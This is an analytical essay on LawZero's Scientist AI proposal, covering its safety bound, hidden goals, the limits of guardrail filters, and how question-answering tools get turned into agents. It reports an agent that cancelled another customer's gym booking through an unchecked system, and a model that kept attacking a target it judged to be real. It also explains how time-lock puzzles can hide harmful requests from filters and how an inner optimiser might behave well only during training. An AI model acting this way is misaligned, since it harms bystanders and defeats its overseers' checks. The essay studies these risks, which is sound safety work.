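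To state the bound, they sort all possible Predictors into bands with roughly equal training scores. R_shell is the largest fraction of dangerous Predictors in any band when the networks' parameters are random, as they are before training. C_bad is the largest factor by which training multiplies the dangerous fraction within a band. At every step of training,

P(the Predictor is dangerous) ≤ C_bad × R_shell.

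For example, if at most one in a billion Predictors in any band is dangerous, and training makes dangerous ones up to a thousand times more common, the probability that training produces a dangerous one is at most one in a million. These numbers are only illustrative.

Within each band, the dangerous fraction after training is at most C_bad times the original fraction, and the original fraction is at most R_shell. The overall probability is an average over the bands, so it can't exceed C_bad × R_shell, which proves the bound. The bound is useful only if this product is small. Bengio and colleagues argue that both factors are small but do not measure them, and they say that neither is directly computable in practice.

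Their argument for a small R_shell is that serious harm takes many coordinated errors. Suppose a Predictor acts as the guardrail for a mental-health chatbot, and the harm is a severe decline in 100 users who were healthy at first. The guardrail might have to misjudge 100 critical messages to each user, or 10,000 in all. If 1% of the Predictors in a band would make any given error, and the errors were independent, the fraction making all of them would be

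0.01^10,000 = 10^−20,000.

Bengio and colleagues say that the theorem does not assume that errors are independent, but the figure depends almost entirely on that assumption. A network that had wrongly learned that flattery is harmless could make all 10,000 errors for the same reason. If one Predictor in a thousand had that flaw, R_shell would be at least 0.001, and a thousandfold enrichment would raise the bound to 1, making it uninformative.

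An appendix replaces the assumption that errors are independent with a geometric argument. It treats a Predictor's errors as a direction in a space with roughly one dimension for every possible question. If that direction were random, 10,000 critical questions out of a billion would receive on average one hundred-thousandth of the total squared error, and a much larger share would be exponentially unlikely. But neural networks generalise, so their errors on similar questions tend to occur together. According to the appendix, the argument can fail if dangerous errors lie in directions that barely affect the training score.

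The argument that C_bad is small depends on consequence-invariance. Training does not favour Predictors for being dangerous, so dangerous ones can become more common only by accident, when the danger happens to accompany a trait that training does favour. Such an accident occurred in the arithmetic experiments by Soubki and colleagues, where models learned to follow wrong hints although the reward depended only on correct answers.

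Developers could try to refute the claim by training many Predictors from different random starts and searching for dangerous ones with similar scores. Finding several would show that the factors are larger than hoped, but the search would prove little if it found none. If one Predictor in a million were dangerous, developers would have to train about a million to expect a single dangerous one.

The safety case also depends on the separate assumption that the exact posterior is safe behind the guardrail. The guardrail checks answers one at a time, so it could miss small risks that add up. If 1,000 answers each raised the log-odds of a disaster by 0.01 and the effects added together, the log-odds would rise by 10, multiplying the odds by about 22,000.

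### What the safety case leaves out

The bound covers only harm from goals hidden in the Predictor itself, not misuse, such as a criminal acting on an honest answer. LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026) says there is no trade-off between accuracy and safety. That may be true of deception, but an accurate answer about making a toxin is more dangerous than a wrong one.

The bound also doesn't cover honest mistakes, because it measures risk as the posterior estimates it. If the data contain no sign that a new chemical is poisonous, the posterior will underestimate the danger, and so will a perfect Predictor.

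Nor does the bound cover agents that people build on top of the Predictor, or several Predictors that interact.

The largest practical gap is in the first stage, where Bengio and colleagues list requirements for rewriting the sources but give no finished algorithm. Someone has to decide what counts as a direct measurement, and most measurements reach the internet as someone's report. A strict rule would leave few plain facts in the data, while a lenient one would let in fabricated results. The team wants doubtful cases recorded as claims, and expects the Predictor to express more uncertainty where this leaves it with too little evidence.

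### Hidden goals and unstated knowledge

Training could still accidentally produce an inner optimiser, which might predict well on almost every question but distort a few answers to pursue a goal. Bengio and colleagues reply that the goal would have to appear either in the Explainer's written explanations, which people can read, or in a coordinated pattern of false safety estimates. The training score penalises those errors, and the Predictor keeps no memory between questions that would help it carry out a plan.

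The penalty could be tiny, though. Suppose questions about harm make up 1% of training, and the network distorts its answers to one in a million of them. Those answers carry a hundred-millionth of the weight in the training score, so the network would score almost exactly as well as one that distorts nothing. A network without memory could still do this, because the same parameters produce every answer and can favour the same goal each time. The reply therefore depends on such networks being rare, which is again the claim about R_shell.

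A model may also represent information that its answers leave out. Researchers call the problem of extracting it "eliciting latent knowledge". For instance, a network might internally represent that a bridge is unsafe but answer as a typical engineer would. Bengio and colleagues reply that users can ask the Predictor about the bridge itself, separately from what engineers say about it. The Explainer also has to put its reasons into words, and training penalises reasons that don't support the conclusion. Bengio and colleagues accept that this solves only part of the problem, because some of what a network represents may never appear in its explanations.

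The reply also assumes that "X is true" keeps its ordinary meaning inside the network and doesn't come to mean "experts say X". Bengio and colleagues expect translations, paraphrases, contradictions and measurements to establish the ordinary meaning, but they treat this as an assumption to test. They suggest testing it with pairs of questions that differ only in whether they ask about a claim or about its truth. The two meanings give different answers only when experts are wrong, and the test will be hardest to apply in those cases because the researchers writing it may not know the right answer either.

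### Predictions about the Predictor

Announcing a prediction can change the outcome, so several answers may each come true if the scaffold releases them. The 2025 proposal was to avoid this by forecasting an imagined world in which the AI does not exist or has no influence. In the 2026 design, the scaffold searches for an answer that remains correct after its release. If there are several, it picks one by an explicit rule that people can audit, such as choosing the answer with the lowest predicted risk of harm. The people who write the rule therefore make the choice instead of the Predictor.

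Another objection is that a sufficiently capable predictor will model itself, and may then start choosing its answers for their effects. The 2025 paper describes Scientist AI as lacking situational awareness, or knowledge of its own place in the world. The newer design loses part of that protection, because a Predictor that forecasts the effects of its own answers needs some model of its own role.

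Bengio and colleagues reply that predicting an effect is different from preferring it. In training, the Predictor treats a released answer as something imposed from outside, and no training signal flows back through the answer's effects. The distinction is reasonable, since people can estimate how others will react to a remark without making it to get that reaction. But the design's safety then depends on the Predictor having no motive to steer those effects, since it already has knowledge it could use to do so.

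Networks may also learn about their own situation without anyone intending it. In an experiment described on LawZero's research page, Fornasiere, Bronzi and colleagues altered the internal activity of language models while they processed one sentence of a text, then asked the models which sentence it was. Models with 8 to 32 billion parameters could easily tell, often with perfect accuracy. One of the alterations imitated dropout, a technique that switches off random parts of a network during training. A model that recognised dropout might be able to tell training from ordinary use. This ability would be harmless in a model without goals, but it could help an inner optimiser behave well only during training.

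### Limits on filtering

LawZero also wants to use Scientist AI as a guardrail that checks the actions of other companies' agents. *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (Ball, Gluch and colleagues, 2025) proves that such filters have limits and applies its results to Scientist AI by name.

Their main proof uses time-lock puzzles, which are messages that someone can write quickly but nobody can read without a set amount of computation. In the original version, the reader must square a number repeatedly, each time keeping only the remainder after dividing by a very large number. Extra computers don't help, because each step depends on the result of the previous one. The writer can take a shortcut because they know the large number's two prime factors.

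An attacker can hide a harmful request in such a puzzle and disguise the puzzle as an ordinary prompt. A model that computes for long enough solves the puzzle and follows the request. A filter that runs much faster than the model can't tell this prompt from an innocent one, so it must allow both or block both. If the model and the attacker share a secret key, even a filter with far more computing time fails.

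The 2025 proposal had already required a guardrail to be at least as capable as the AI it guards, which answers the argument about faster filters. Ball and colleagues respond that anyone who has a system that capable and trustworthy has little reason to use the untrusted AI. That doesn't quite follow, because an agent no more intelligent than a Predictor can still do work the Predictor can't, such as spending hours repairing a program.

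Another of their theorems, about filters that check a model's outputs, is harder to answer. It holds even when the filter runs for longer than the model. For any language model, there is a second model and a standard of harm such that the second model's outputs are harmful by that standard, but no efficient filter can distinguish them from the first model's. A more capable guardrail is therefore not guaranteed to catch every harmful output.

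Both theorems show that such models exist, but they don't show that ordinary models behave this way. Ball and colleagues call their construction for the first theorem contrived, but point out that contrived weaknesses in cryptography have led to real thefts. A guardrail could still stop most harmful actions, particularly those of agents that aren't trying to get past it. The theorems have no bearing on whether a Predictor would have goals of its own.

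### What LawZero has built and tested

The 2026 safety case is theoretical. It proposes experiments but reports none on a trained Predictor. It leaves two tasks to future work, which are finding an efficient way to approximate the posterior and testing its assumptions about language. LawZero says it is also researching agents based on the design.

LawZero's immediate aim is a guardrail that attaches to existing models, according to Patriquin, and the company has not decided on its eventual product. The plan in the 2025 paper was to make an early guardrail by fine-tuning an existing frontier model. But the safety case requires a Predictor that does not start from a pretrained language model, because such a model has already learned to imitate people. A fine-tuned guardrail might work well, but the safety bound would not apply to it.

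Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, describe Scientist AI as a bet on architecture. They think developers might be able to combine it with the usual way of training language models, but say that finding out would take substantial experimental work.

One outside test measures a property that the design aims for, though in ordinary models. Potash (2026), in *Latent Coherence*, checked whether seven current language models give the same answer directly as they do by way of a hidden cause. In one type of question, a source with a known track record reports something, and the hidden cause is whether the source is careful. Suppose a model gives a 70% chance that the source is careful. It also says that the report is true with probability 0.9 if the source is careful and 0.5 if not. The report should then be true with probability

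0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.78.

If the model's direct answer is 0.85, the gap is 0.47 in log-odds. Potash put every question in a separate conversation, so that a model could not adjust one answer to fit another.

The average gap was 0.08 for OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol and 0.12 for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, both less than two percentage points. Neither model had Scientist AI training, so ordinary training can produce much of this consistency, at least on short questions with calculable answers. The other five models had larger average gaps, from 0.15 to 0.37. On the hardest questions, which linked several claims and described probabilities only in words, the average gap reached 0.64 for Gemini 3.8 Flash and 0.80 for Claude Haiku 5.5.

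Within every model, larger gaps tended to accompany larger errors, with correlations between 0.40 and 0.62. A guardrail could therefore use inconsistency as a warning sign even when nobody knows the right answer. Part of this correlation is automatic, since two answers that are far apart can't both be close to the truth.

The results are less encouraging for the Explainer, which is supposed to improve answers by going through hidden causes. When Gemini's two answers clearly disagreed, the one that went through the hidden cause was closer to the truth in 64% of cases. For Haiku and DeepSeek V4-Pro, the direct answer was more accurate on average. A trained Predictor might do better, because its training would penalise such disagreements. But a consistent model isn't necessarily honest, and one that understated every related risk by matching amounts would still pass Potash's test.

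## How a question-answerer is turned into an agent

Even if LawZero trains a Predictor without goals, other people can still build an agent from it. They need to supply a goal, a way of acting, and a short program that repeatedly queries the Predictor for what to do next.

### The conversion loop

In its simplest form, the program looks like this:

```
history = empty
repeat:
    step = oracle("Which next step best serves this goal?", goal, history)
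    if step is "stop": end
    result = carry_out(step)
    add step and result to history
```

The oracle only answers a question, in the third line. The fifth line is ordinary code that might send an email or run a command. The goal is text the programmer typed in. If the oracle gives only probabilities, another program can list possible steps, query the oracle for the probability that each one achieves the goal, and pick the step with the highest.

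The loop removes the step where a person reads the answer and decides what to do with it. Lu and Bengio (2026), in *AI Safety*, describe an everyday case of this going wrong. An Australian man was fourth on the waiting list for a gym class and asked OpenClaw, a personal agent running on Anthropic's Claude, whether it could move him up. The agent found that the booking system did not check who was cancelling a reservation, and tested this by removing the first person on the list. The man, now third, told it to undo the change, but it could not restore the reservation. If the same model had only described the weakness in a chat window, he could have chosen not to cancel the other customer's place.

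Tallinn's "master" program of 2011 was a loop of this kind. His example queries an oracle for the data to send over the internet to minimise the oxygen in the atmosphere. Later the same month, he asked Karnofsky whether it would be "rather trivial" to turn the tool into an agent by adding such a "master function".

"Probably though not definitely," Karnofsky answered. He said a program that can only send data might achieve less than a well-funded, able-bodied human. But he thought a sufficiently intelligent program would probably overcome this limit, so he conceded most of the technical point.

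His main defence was that even a greedy owner would ask the machine directly for whatever would bring power, and would be afraid to let it act by itself. More generally, he expected people to connect software to an acting agent only once they were "very confident in the safety of doing so". Tallinn was much less optimistic. He thought there was a less than 10% chance, and probably less than 1%, that the first general AI would be a tool, work without side effects and never help anyone build another kind of AI.

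Developers have not waited for the confidence Karnofsky expected. But he was thinking of a machine that could help its owner take over the world, and a gym-booking agent poses much less risk to its owner. People might become more careful as the systems become more powerful. However, they will already have the loop, the permissions and the customers in place, and upgrading to a more powerful model may take only a one-line code change.

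### When the best plan is to build an agent

In *Tools want to become agents*, Stuart Armstrong gives a separate reason to expect conversion. Suppose someone asks a tool AI for the best plan to achieve a goal with the resources they have. A good plan makes full use of the most effective resources, including the AI itself. Armstrong therefore argues that, for almost any goal, the best plan will be to turn the tool into an agent with that goal, and that this plan gets better the smarter the AI is. The conversion might not be explicit in the plan. It could be a by-product of something complicated, or the plan could just have people consult the tool constantly and always follow its advice.

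For example, a clinic wants to remind 5,000 patients about a vaccination. The tool predicts that staff could reach 3,000 of them by telephone within the budget, but that it could reach 4,800 itself if the clinic connected it to the telephone and appointment systems. A program that ranks plans by the number of patients reached will rank the second plan higher.

The tool can do this without wanting anything, just as a route planner can recommend a ferry without wanting people to take it. The title of Armstrong's post is therefore stronger than his argument. He adds that the tool might be motivated to conceal this part of its plan, depending on how its programmers set up its preferences. For that, the program would also have to choose its words for their effect on the reader.

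Commenters objected that a tool told to do something and stop would not create an agent, because the agent would not stop. The reply was that "suggest a plan and stop" does not restrict what the plan contains. Another commenter pointed out that Google Maps doesn't give you the route to Timbuktu if you ask for Tunbridge Wells, but Google Maps only compares roads. Armstrong's argument applies when the tool can consider plans that involve itself and the score doesn't penalize the loss of human control. The clinic would get a different answer if it asked for the best plan in which staff make every call.

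*Some Thoughts on Bengio's Scientist AI* makes the same objection to LawZero's 2025 proposal. If someone asked how to cure cancer, the system might output a plan that included building an agent to find the cure. A person would still have to carry out the plan, but that is a safeguard only if the plan is short enough to check.

One commenter on Armstrong's post asked how to keep people from making a tool more of an agent when "each little bit seems like a good idea at the time". Over the following decade, people largely did turn tools into agents in this gradual way.

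### From loops to products

In 2022, researchers at Princeton and Google introduced ReAct, a way of prompting a language model to alternate between written reasoning and actions such as searching Wikipedia. The model needed no further training. In spring 2023, hobbyists released Auto-GPT and BabyAGI, which prompted OpenAI's models to break a goal into tasks, work on them and add new tasks to the list. The first version of BabyAGI was under 200 lines of code. Both programs attracted a lot of attention, but they often got stuck in loops or lost track of what they had already done.

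In 2024, a Princeton team measured how much the scaffold contributed. It gave OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo 300 bug reports from open-source software and tested three arrangements without changing the model.

| What GPT-4 Turbo could do | Faults it fixed |
|---|---|
| Read a selection of relevant files and answer once | 2.7% |
| Run commands in a loop, using an ordinary command line | 11% |
| Run a loop with commands designed for language models, in a scaffold called SWE-agent | 18% |

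The loop alone roughly quadrupled the success rate, and better commands then increased that rate by more than half. But the best setup still failed on four out of five faults.

Further training made a large difference too. Later in 2024, Anthropic tested its models on a related set of 500 faults, using a simple scaffold with one tool for running commands and another for editing files. The original Claude 3.5 Sonnet fixed 33% of them, and an upgraded version fixed 49%. Anthropic did not say how much of the upgrade was reinforcement learning.

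The following year, companies began to sell agents whose models they had trained for the loop. OpenAI used reinforcement learning to train the models behind Operator, which clicks and types in a web browser, and deep research, which browses for many minutes and then writes a report. Anthropic released Claude Code, which works on a programmer's files. By 2026 there were also personal agents such as OpenClaw and agents that run indefinitely.

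In an April 2026 interview with Bengio for 80,000 Hours, a careers charity, the interviewer recalled that models from a year or two earlier were extremely knowledgeable but struggled to navigate a web page, and that it took a lot of extra training to make them useful at acting. This fits the measurements, though they can't cleanly separate the scaffold's contribution from the training's, because each depends on the other. A loop is of little use to a model that chooses bad steps, and a model that has learned to correct its mistakes can't do so if it only gets one answer.

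It is easy to turn an oracle into some kind of agent, but it has been hard to make a good one. Most of the work comes before anyone attaches the loop. Once a developer has trained a model to choose good steps, a customer who can send it questions can write the loop in an afternoon. An oracle with no such training might make a clumsier agent, at least at first.

### An agent made from an honest Predictor

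LawZero now wants to turn a question-answerer into an agent deliberately. Rob Wiblin, who interviewed Bengio for 80,000 Hours, said the biggest practical objection to Scientist AI had been that people want agents and Scientist AI isn't one. Bengio told him that an honest Predictor can become a capable agent and keep the same kind of safety guarantees.

The method starts from the conversion loop. The system asks the Predictor how likely each possible action is to achieve both the user's goal G and a safety goal S, and favours actions a with a high value of

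Q(G and S | c, do(a)),

where c is the context and Q is the Predictor's estimate. The Predictor could learn practical skills from records of what other agents did and what happened next, without earning rewards for its own results.

Lu and Bengio describe a version in which the scaffold receives the goal, makes a plan and proposes actions, and the Predictor checks them. In their example, the scaffold proposes installing a software patch. The Predictor estimates how likely the patch is to repair a security weakness, interrupt an essential service or introduce a new weakness. Suppose one patch has a 95% chance of repairing the weakness and a 10% chance of interrupting the service, while another has chances of 85% and 1%. If the limit for interruptions is 5%, the scaffold installs the second patch. If both exceeded the limit, it could ask a person.

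Searching for the best action can also find the Predictor's mistakes. Suppose a scaffold considers a million plans, 10,000 of them harmful, and the Predictor wrongly passes one harmful plan in a thousand. About ten harmful plans then get through. If harmful plans tend to achieve the goal better, as cancelling other people's reservations does, the scaffold will choose one of those ten over all the safe plans. The search selects for the Predictor's errors even though they are rare and not deliberate.

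Bengio recognises this problem, and told 80,000 Hours that if developers train the acting part separately, it could learn to find actions that the guardrail wrongly accepts. He proposes using one network for both jobs and controlling how both parts learn, so that training does not push the acting part towards actions for which the guardrail is unreliable. The Predictor would also estimate how reliable each of its answers is, and the system could reject a question if the answer was too uncertain. Bengio says that this agent would have an exponentially small probability of achieving any harmful goal that a network with random parameters could achieve only by extraordinary luck.

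He has not yet published a proof of this for agents, which the July 2026 safety case by Bengio and colleagues leaves to future work. That safety case also assumes that withholding an answer is the cautious choice, an assumption that is harder to satisfy for an agent. An agent that stops halfway through moving a hospital's records to a new system could do more damage than one that finishes. Bengio and colleagues accept that an agent needs a safe default action, which someone would have to work out for each kind of task.

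*A Safety Guarantee and Its Boundary* raises two further doubts, both about the 2025 work. An earlier guardrail from Bengio's group blocks an action if the most pessimistic of the plausible theories about the world gives too high a chance of harm. The theorem behind it holds only if the true theory is among those the system considers. Checking this for a system that acts in the open world would mean checking that its whole picture of the world is adequate, which is much of the original safety problem. The second doubt is that the argument that the Predictor lacks goals applies only until someone adds a scaffold, which no theorem about training can prevent.

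Bengio's plan for a safe agent partly addresses the second doubt, because people who can get a good agent with a guardrail have less reason to build one without a guardrail. But he concedes that somebody could remove the guardrail or tell the system to fend for itself. Wiblin reports that critics doubt the approach would be that technically solid in practice and worry that it will arrive too late to matter.

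### Goals in code and goals in training

A safe oracle therefore doesn't prevent unsafe agents, since anyone who can question it can run it in a loop with a bad goal. The resulting agent may still be less dangerous than one whose goals come from training, because its goal is a line of text that people can read, change or delete. If they delete it, an oracle without goals of its own has nothing left to pursue. People can't remove a learned goal, such as seeking a grader's approval, by deleting a line of text.

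A readable goal can still lead to unforeseen actions. An agent told to "move me up the waiting list" might cancel another person's place, which the instruction doesn't mention. The loop can also produce instrumental goals. If the scaffold is used to ask which step would most help a month-long project, an honest oracle may correctly answer that preventing a shutdown would. But this answer appears in the scaffold's records, where a person or a fixed rule can reject it before the scaffold acts on it.

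Reading an agent's code cannot always show whether the agent is safe. *Pandora's Toolbox Or Why Agent Safety Cannot Be Verified* (2026) defines an agent's policy as a rule that takes the context so far and gives the next action. The policy is unsafe on an input if it ever requests a machine from a forbidden set. A policy could run some program and then request a forbidden machine. It would make that request only if the program eventually stopped, and Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no algorithm can decide this for every program. So no general test can tell all safe policies from unsafe ones. A scaffold can avoid the problem by checking each request against the forbidden set when it arrives, but this only works for dangers that somebody thought to include.

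Without such a control, the outcome depends on what the model has learned. Lu and Bengio describe security tests in which Claude models were supposed to attack simulated targets, but a configuration error had connected the test machines to the real internet. In one incident, an older model realised that its target was probably real and continued anyway. In another, a newer model came to the same conclusion and stopped. This was not a controlled comparison, but in both incidents the model decided whether to continue. A scaffold with a list of authorised addresses could have blocked both attacks.

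Readable scaffolds may also be hard to preserve, because moving the loop inside the oracle can be more efficient. Wang shows that an oracle that keeps its own notes can do the same work with fewer tokens than one that must be sent the relevant history with every question. Suppose a task takes 100 steps and each adds 1,000 tokens to the history. A scaffold that resends everything before each step sends 4.95 million tokens in total, although the task produces only 100,000. An oracle that keeps notes avoids most of this repetition, but the program that called it receives only the final answer, so the intermediate steps are hidden from anyone who might want to check them.

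## Whether systems that act learn more and do better science

Gwern gives a reason besides commercial demand to expect agents to replace oracles. He argues that a system that chooses its own actions will be more intelligent, even when it only has to answer a question, because it can also choose what to compute, read and test. If he is right, developers who keep a system from acting also make it worse at giving advice.

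### Choices inside the machine

Gwern uses "action" very broadly. An image classifier acts when it examines one corner of a photograph more closely, or stops early because the photograph is easy. A training program acts when it picks the next examples or decides how far to change the parameters. A system can also act by asking for new data, redesigning its own network or running an experiment. For example, a classifier that has seen 99 photographs of dogs and one of a cat would learn more from another cat than from another dog, so it helps if the classifier can ask for one.

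Many of these choices are harmless. Gwern counts attention, which lets a network give some parts of its input more weight than others, as a kind of action. Nearly every modern language model uses it, including pure text predictors, and this weighting isn't aimed at changing anything outside the calculation. The choices that matter for the oracle debate are those where a system gathers data or affects something beyond its own computation.

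Go is one of Gwern's best examples. DeepMind's AlphaGo first learned to predict moves in human games, then improved from professional to superhuman level by playing against itself. Self-play produced positions that no human game contained. A program trained only on human games can respond badly to a hopeless strategy, because good players never try it, so the data contain no replies to it.

DeepMind later made a cleaner comparison by training one network, AlphaGo Zero, entirely by self-play and another of the same design on human games. AlphaGo Zero was the stronger player within 24 hours. Go suits self-play unusually well, though, because a computer can simulate the game perfectly and always determine the winner. Cancer researchers have no perfect simulator and can't always tell whether an idea worked.

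### The superset argument

Gwern also offers what he calls a trivial proof that agents can match tools at anything. An agent can always decline to act and just answer. If T is the set of policies open to a tool, A is the larger set open to an agent, and V(π) is how well policy π performs, then

max V(π) over A ≥ max V(π) over T.

This is true, but it compares the best policy in each set, and training may find a policy that is far from the best. Gwern partly addresses this problem by adding that the agent needs enough data to learn when acting doesn't help, and must look far enough ahead to benefit from exploration.

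Suppose a model can answer from memory or search the web first. On easy questions, memory is right 95% of the time and searching 90%, because a bad page sometimes misleads the model. On hard questions, memory is right 40% of the time and searching 70%. If nine questions in ten are easy, the three obvious policies score as follows:

| Policy | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| Never search | 89.5% |
| Always search | 88.0% |
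| Search only on hard questions | 92.5% |

The best agent outperforms the tool, but an agent that has learned to always search does worse. Unlearning this habit takes a lot of data. The model would need about 220 attempts with searching and about 220 without for the five-point difference on easy questions to be twice its standard error, and it might have to unlearn the habit separately for medicine, law and chess.

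Training for results can also make a system worse at a tool's job of predicting accurately. AlphaGo Zero's self-taught network played better than the network trained on human games but was less accurate at predicting human professionals' moves. OpenAI reported a similar loss in 2023. On a set of multiple-choice questions, the probabilities GPT-4 gave after training only to predict text differed from its actual accuracy by 0.7 percentage points on average. After further training, which included reinforcement learning from human ratings, the gap was 7.4 points.

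An agent can also fail to use an ability it has until people push it to. In July 2026, Anthropic published work in which its model Claude Mythos found mathematical flaws in HAWK, a digital signature scheme, and in a weakened version of the AES cipher. The programmer Simon Willison (2026) picked out the researchers' prompts as the best part. In one, they complained that the models "tend to think it is impossible to solve so they don't try". In others, they told the model not to switch to a different target and to find something worth publishing.

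Gwern accepts that agents are harder to build, can need much more computation to train, and may learn either more or less from each example. He expects their advantage to grow as computers get bigger and problems get harder. This is a prediction about how training will go, which the superset argument can't settle.

### Choosing what to measure

Gwern's argument is strongest when applied to choosing data. Suppose a metallurgist knows that an alloy melts between 0 and 1,000 °C and wants to find the melting point to within one degree, or 0.001 of the range. Each test heats a sample to one temperature and shows whether it melts.

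If the metallurgist picks temperatures at random, n tests leave a gap around the melting point that is about 2,000/n degrees wide on average. A guess from the middle of the gap is then within one degree after about a thousand tests. It is much quicker to test at 500 °C, then at 250 or 750 depending on the result, and keep halving the range. Ten tests leave a gap of

1,000 / 2¹⁰ ≈ 0.98 degrees.

To reach an error of ε, random testing takes a number of tests proportional to 1/ε, while choosing each test to halve the remaining possibilities takes a number proportional to log(1/ε). For an error of one in a million, that is about a million random tests or twenty chosen ones. Gwern takes these rates from a survey of active learning, the branch of machine learning in which a system picks its own training examples, and notes that they come from a toy problem. The saving is usually smaller in messier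 problems.

Most of the benefit comes from seeing some results before choosing the next test. A metallurgist who fixes an evenly spaced list in advance still needs 999 tests. But a few rounds are enough to get most of the saving:

| Rounds | Tests in each round | Total tests |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 999 | 999 |
| 2 | 31 | 62 |
| 3 | 9 | 27 |
| 10 | 1 | 10 |

If the laboratory has nine furnaces and each test takes a day, three rounds take three days, while the plan with the fewest tests takes ten days. A person could easily read the results each evening and approve the next batch.

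Choosing data well doesn't require goals in the world either. Bengio and colleagues argued in 2025 that probabilistic predictions can be turned into experimental designs, so that scientific discovery doesn't need agents trained by reinforcement learning. The standard way to do this is to score each possible experiment by its expected information gain,

H(θ) − E[H(θ | result)],

where θ is the unknown quantity and H is entropy, a measure of uncertainty in bits. The formula subtracts the uncertainty that would remain after the experiment, on average, from the uncertainty now.

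Suppose the alloy's melting point is equally likely to be any of 1,000 values. The uncertainty is log₂ 1,000, or about 9.97 bits. A test at 500 °C leaves 500 possibilities whether or not the sample melts, so its expected information gain is 1 bit. A test at 100 °C has a one-in-ten chance of leaving 100 possibilities and a nine-in-ten chance of leaving 900, so its expected gain is about 0.47 bits. An oracle can supply the probabilities, a few lines of ordinary code can compare the expected gains, and a technician can heat the sample.

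Ross King and colleagues tested a rule of this general kind in 2004 with a "robot scientist" that investigated the functions of yeast genes. The program chose experiments by weighing the cost of each against how well it would separate the remaining hypotheses. It did about as well as people. Picking experiments at random cost about 100 times as much, and always picking the cheapest cost about three times as much. The robot handled the samples, but the saving came from the selection rule, and a technician following the same list would have saved as much on experiments.

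Strictly speaking, the selection rule is a very simple agent, because it chooses an experiment for the result it expects. Its only goal is to reduce uncertainty about θ, and neither power nor money counts toward that goal. It can still recommend a terrible experiment. For example, the most informative way to learn a drug's lethal dose is to give people doses close to it, and the formula doesn't penalize the harm. Someone therefore has to remove unacceptable experiments from the list before the rule chooses one. The quantity θ must also be something the experiment can't change. Otherwise, an experiment that forced θ to a known value would score very well.

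### Where a fixed procedure runs out

Some scientific work is too fast for a person to approve each step. In 2022, DeepMind and the Swiss Plasma Center used reinforcement learning in a simulator to train a network that controls plasma in an experimental fusion device. The network adjusted 19 magnetic coils 10,000 times a second. A person who took one second to approve each adjustment would need almost three hours to get through one second of operation.

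Delays from human checking also add up over long tasks. If a mathematician spends 30 seconds checking each of the 20,000 steps in a search for a proof, the checking takes about 167 hours, or four working weeks. But this delay only rules out a human in the loop, meaning a person who must approve or carry out each consequential step. A fixed program could approve the steps instead, for instance by testing whether each step of the proof is valid.

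Fixed scoring rules have more trouble with plans whose value appears only after several steps. Suppose a disease occurs when exactly one of two genes is active, and each gene is equally likely to be active or inactive. Measuring either gene alone leaves the chance of disease at one half, so each measurement on its own has an expected gain of zero. A rule that scores only the next experiment would therefore have no reason to measure either gene, even though measuring both would show whether the disease occurs.

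Planning further ahead quickly takes much more computation. Suppose there are 20 possible experiments, each with two possible results, and a plan covers five steps. A full plan must name an experiment for each of the 31 situations that could arise, so there are 20³¹, or about 2 × 10⁴⁰, possible plans. Good algorithms avoid listing them all, but they rely on guesses about which lines are worth exploring, as chess programs do.

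The hardest cases are those where nobody can list the options beforehand. A programmer chasing a fault, for example, devises each new test after reading the latest error message. An oracle could invent the next test, and code could run it and return the result, but that loop turns the oracle into an agent. Bengio's reply to the argument from intelligence therefore works well when scientists can describe the possible experiments in advance, but less well when most of the work is inventing the next step.

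### What predictors have done alone

DeepMind's AlphaFold 2, the best-known scientific success of AI, only answers questions. It predicts a protein's three-dimensional shape from its sequence of amino acids. In a 2020 contest on structures that the entrants had not seen, its median error along the protein's backbone was 0.96 ångströms, less than the width of a carbon atom, compared with 2.8 ångströms for the next best method. DeepMind and a European institute later published predictions for more than 200 million proteins, which biologists look up as needed.

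AlphaFold didn't have to choose its data because people had already done so. It learned mostly from about 170,000 protein structures that laboratories had determined over several decades. Prediction alone works best in fields with an archive like this, and many fields have none.

Google DeepMind's GNoME, published in 2023, predicts whether a hypothetical crystal would be stable, and it helped generate part of its own training data. After each round of training, a fixed program picked the most promising candidates, checked them with standard physics calculations and added the results to the training data. In the version that started by modifying known crystals, the share of chosen candidates that passed the check rose from under 6% to over 80% in six rounds. The developers got the benefit that Gwern describes without giving the model any control over what happened next.

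### Proofs and factoring records

The strongest evidence for autonomy comes from mathematics, where AI has progressed quickly. Willison (2025) quotes Scott Aaronson, a computer scientist at the University of Texas at Austin, on working with GPT-5 in September 2025. Aaronson told the model why its first suggestion was wrong, and a few rounds later he had something useful. The resulting paper, whose abstract appears in *The QMA Singularity*, proves a limit on how reliable certain quantum methods of checking proofs can become. Aaronson thought GPT-5 almost certainly couldn't write a whole research paper, but that it could help an expert who was stuck.

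Fourteen months later, AI proved the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture. Aaronson and Andris Ambainis had asked whether a quantum computer could answer a yes-or-no question about random data with exponentially fewer looks at the data than an ordinary computer, and the proof shows that it can't. The startup Physical Superintelligence (PSI) reports in *A proof of the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture* (2026) that it ran several copies of a non-public Anthropic model inside its own research system. The system completed a proof on the third day, and the proof checker Lean accepted it. PSI then set the system to work on related problems, and the system improved the result twice while working on them.

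The theorem is itself about choosing what to read. PSI illustrates the mathematics with a function of four bits,

f(x) = 0.1 + 0.5x₄ + 0.2x₁x₂ + 0.1x₃.

The value of f can be treated as the probability that a quantum computer outputs yes. An ordinary computer has to estimate it from as few bits as possible. A bit's influence is the squared change in f when the bit flips, averaged over all inputs. The influence is 0.25 for bit 4, 0.02 for bits 1 and 2, and 0.01 for bit 3. The ordinary computer should therefore read bit 4, which narrows the possible values of f to a range of 0.3, and then recalculate the influences. The conjecture is that as long as f varies a lot, some bit has enough influence to be worth reading. This rule for choosing bits adapts to every result, but it is as mechanical as the search for a melting point.

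The proof shows that a long autonomous run can produce important mathematics, but not how much the autonomy contributed. Aaronson, who co-authored the conjecture, writes in *Aaronson-Ambainis Conjecture proved! (By AI, of course)* (2026) that he does not know what PSI's system added to the model. He was surprised that the proof was not among the results OpenAI released in October, since he assumed that OpenAI had tried to find one. This suggests that the system mattered, but only weakly, because the two companies also used different models.

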